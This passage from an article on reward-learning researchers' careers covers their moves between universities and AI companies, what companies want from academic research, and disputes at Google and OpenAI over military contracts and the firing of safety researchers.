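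Turner's work moved further from where it started. At CHAI he wanted to know how a reward schedule, a learning algorithm and an environment together produce particular circuits in a network, such as one that makes Pac-Man move away when a ghost is near. This question was about what a network learns from a reward, whereas classical reward learning is about which reward the designer should write down. His later research at Google DeepMind included steering vectors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Alex Turner*. These change a language model's behaviour while it runs by altering its internal activity, and they need no reward.

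Korbak wrote his doctorate on RLHF at the University of Sussex, then worked on training models to be honest at Anthropic and on AI control at the UK AI Security Institute. Within a few years he was monitoring language-model agents for misalignment at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Milli's research may have changed the least of anyone's in the table. At Meta she still works on her thesis subject, designing and learning objectives for systems that interact with people, and she measures the effects of ranking algorithms on social media.

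Dragan has continued to work in both industry and academia. A list of her publications, *Anca D. Dragan*, includes 2025 papers on empowering programmers, on controlling recommender systems in ordinary language and on monitoring a model's reasoning. The papers with Berkeley students suggest that a professor on leave can continue academic research, at least for a while.

### What companies want from universities

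Universities lose supervisors and potential professors through these departures, but they have also made some gains. CHAI's earlier graduates set up groups at MIT, Stanford and Princeton, and two of its former postdoctoral researchers now teach at Oregon State and the University of Southern California. People inside companies can also tell academics what would be useful, though Shah says surprisingly few academics ask.

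His advice to outside researchers explains why so little reward-learning theory has reached commercial models. Google DeepMind is likely to use outside work only if it solves or measures a problem the company already cares about. Datasets, evaluations and monitors are the easiest contributions to adopt. He thinks research that only improves understanding is still worth doing, but that researchers shouldn't expect a company to use it soon. The Oxford theorems on when inverse reinforcement learning can fail are this kind of research.

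Shah would also want a proposed solution to add little computing, keep users' waits short and require few teams to cooperate to install it. REVOIR would have trouble keeping waits short, however well it chooses its questions, because it simulates a user's answers to several possible questions before each turn of a conversation.

Shah also thinks that universities reward the wrong things. An academic who wants to publish has a reason to prefer a novel, complicated method and little reason to spend weeks improving the simple baseline, and a reviewer can't easily tell if she didn't, whereas companies want the simplest method that works. This is a fair warning about much of the reward learning literature, where a new algorithm's advantage often depends on how much effort went into improving the old one. Some academics did check this, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF.

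Outsiders can also misread a company's failures. For a year or two, academics published ways to jailbreak chatbots and concluded that companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind wasn't trying to stop jailbreaks then, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. It has since started. Early jailbreaks are therefore weaker evidence for the theories that trace them to hidden context or to rare replies in the training data, since some may have worked simply because nobody was defending against them.

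People who move to a company to do research may end up doing less of it. Shah said his team had plenty of ideas but too few people to implement them. Compared with one or two years earlier, it needed more software engineers who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer people who wanted to find the best possible method and write a paper about it.

### Publishing and speaking out

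Company researchers publish, as the long list of papers from Google DeepMind shows, but they don't decide alone what to release. Shah began his interview by stressing that he spoke for himself, not Google. He called the company paranoid about its public statements, which he considers a strength because it makes them more reliable. He also sees a case for keeping some technical advances secret, since sharing information with outsiders makes it more likely to leak.

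He also values people outside the companies, because independent evaluators with good access can study a company in detail without the biases of its employees. METR, where Chan works, is one such evaluator. If he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be to work on scorecards that rate companies' safety practices.

Turner resigned from Google after it signed a deal with the Pentagon over his objections, a dispute that had nothing to do with reward learning. In early 2026 he had tried to stop the company from selling AI to the Pentagon without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. By his account, he posted criticism in internal channels, gathered about 250 signatures for a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, all without talking to the press. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told staff that the company's AI principles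 hadn't changed. Turner replies that a 2025 revision removed their explicit bans on weapons and surveillance.

Turner's essay also gives an example of people outside companies not using their freedom to speak. He writes that Russell agreed, at a conference in February 2026, to seek a public statement supporting Anthropic from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell founded. Anthropic had refused similar terms from the Pentagon. Russell called the Pentagon's pressure an "extortion racket" on stage, but the association never held the promised poll of its members and published nothing. This is only Turner's account, and he says the association's interim director gave him several reasons, including that it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline.

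The other dispute involves Korbak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
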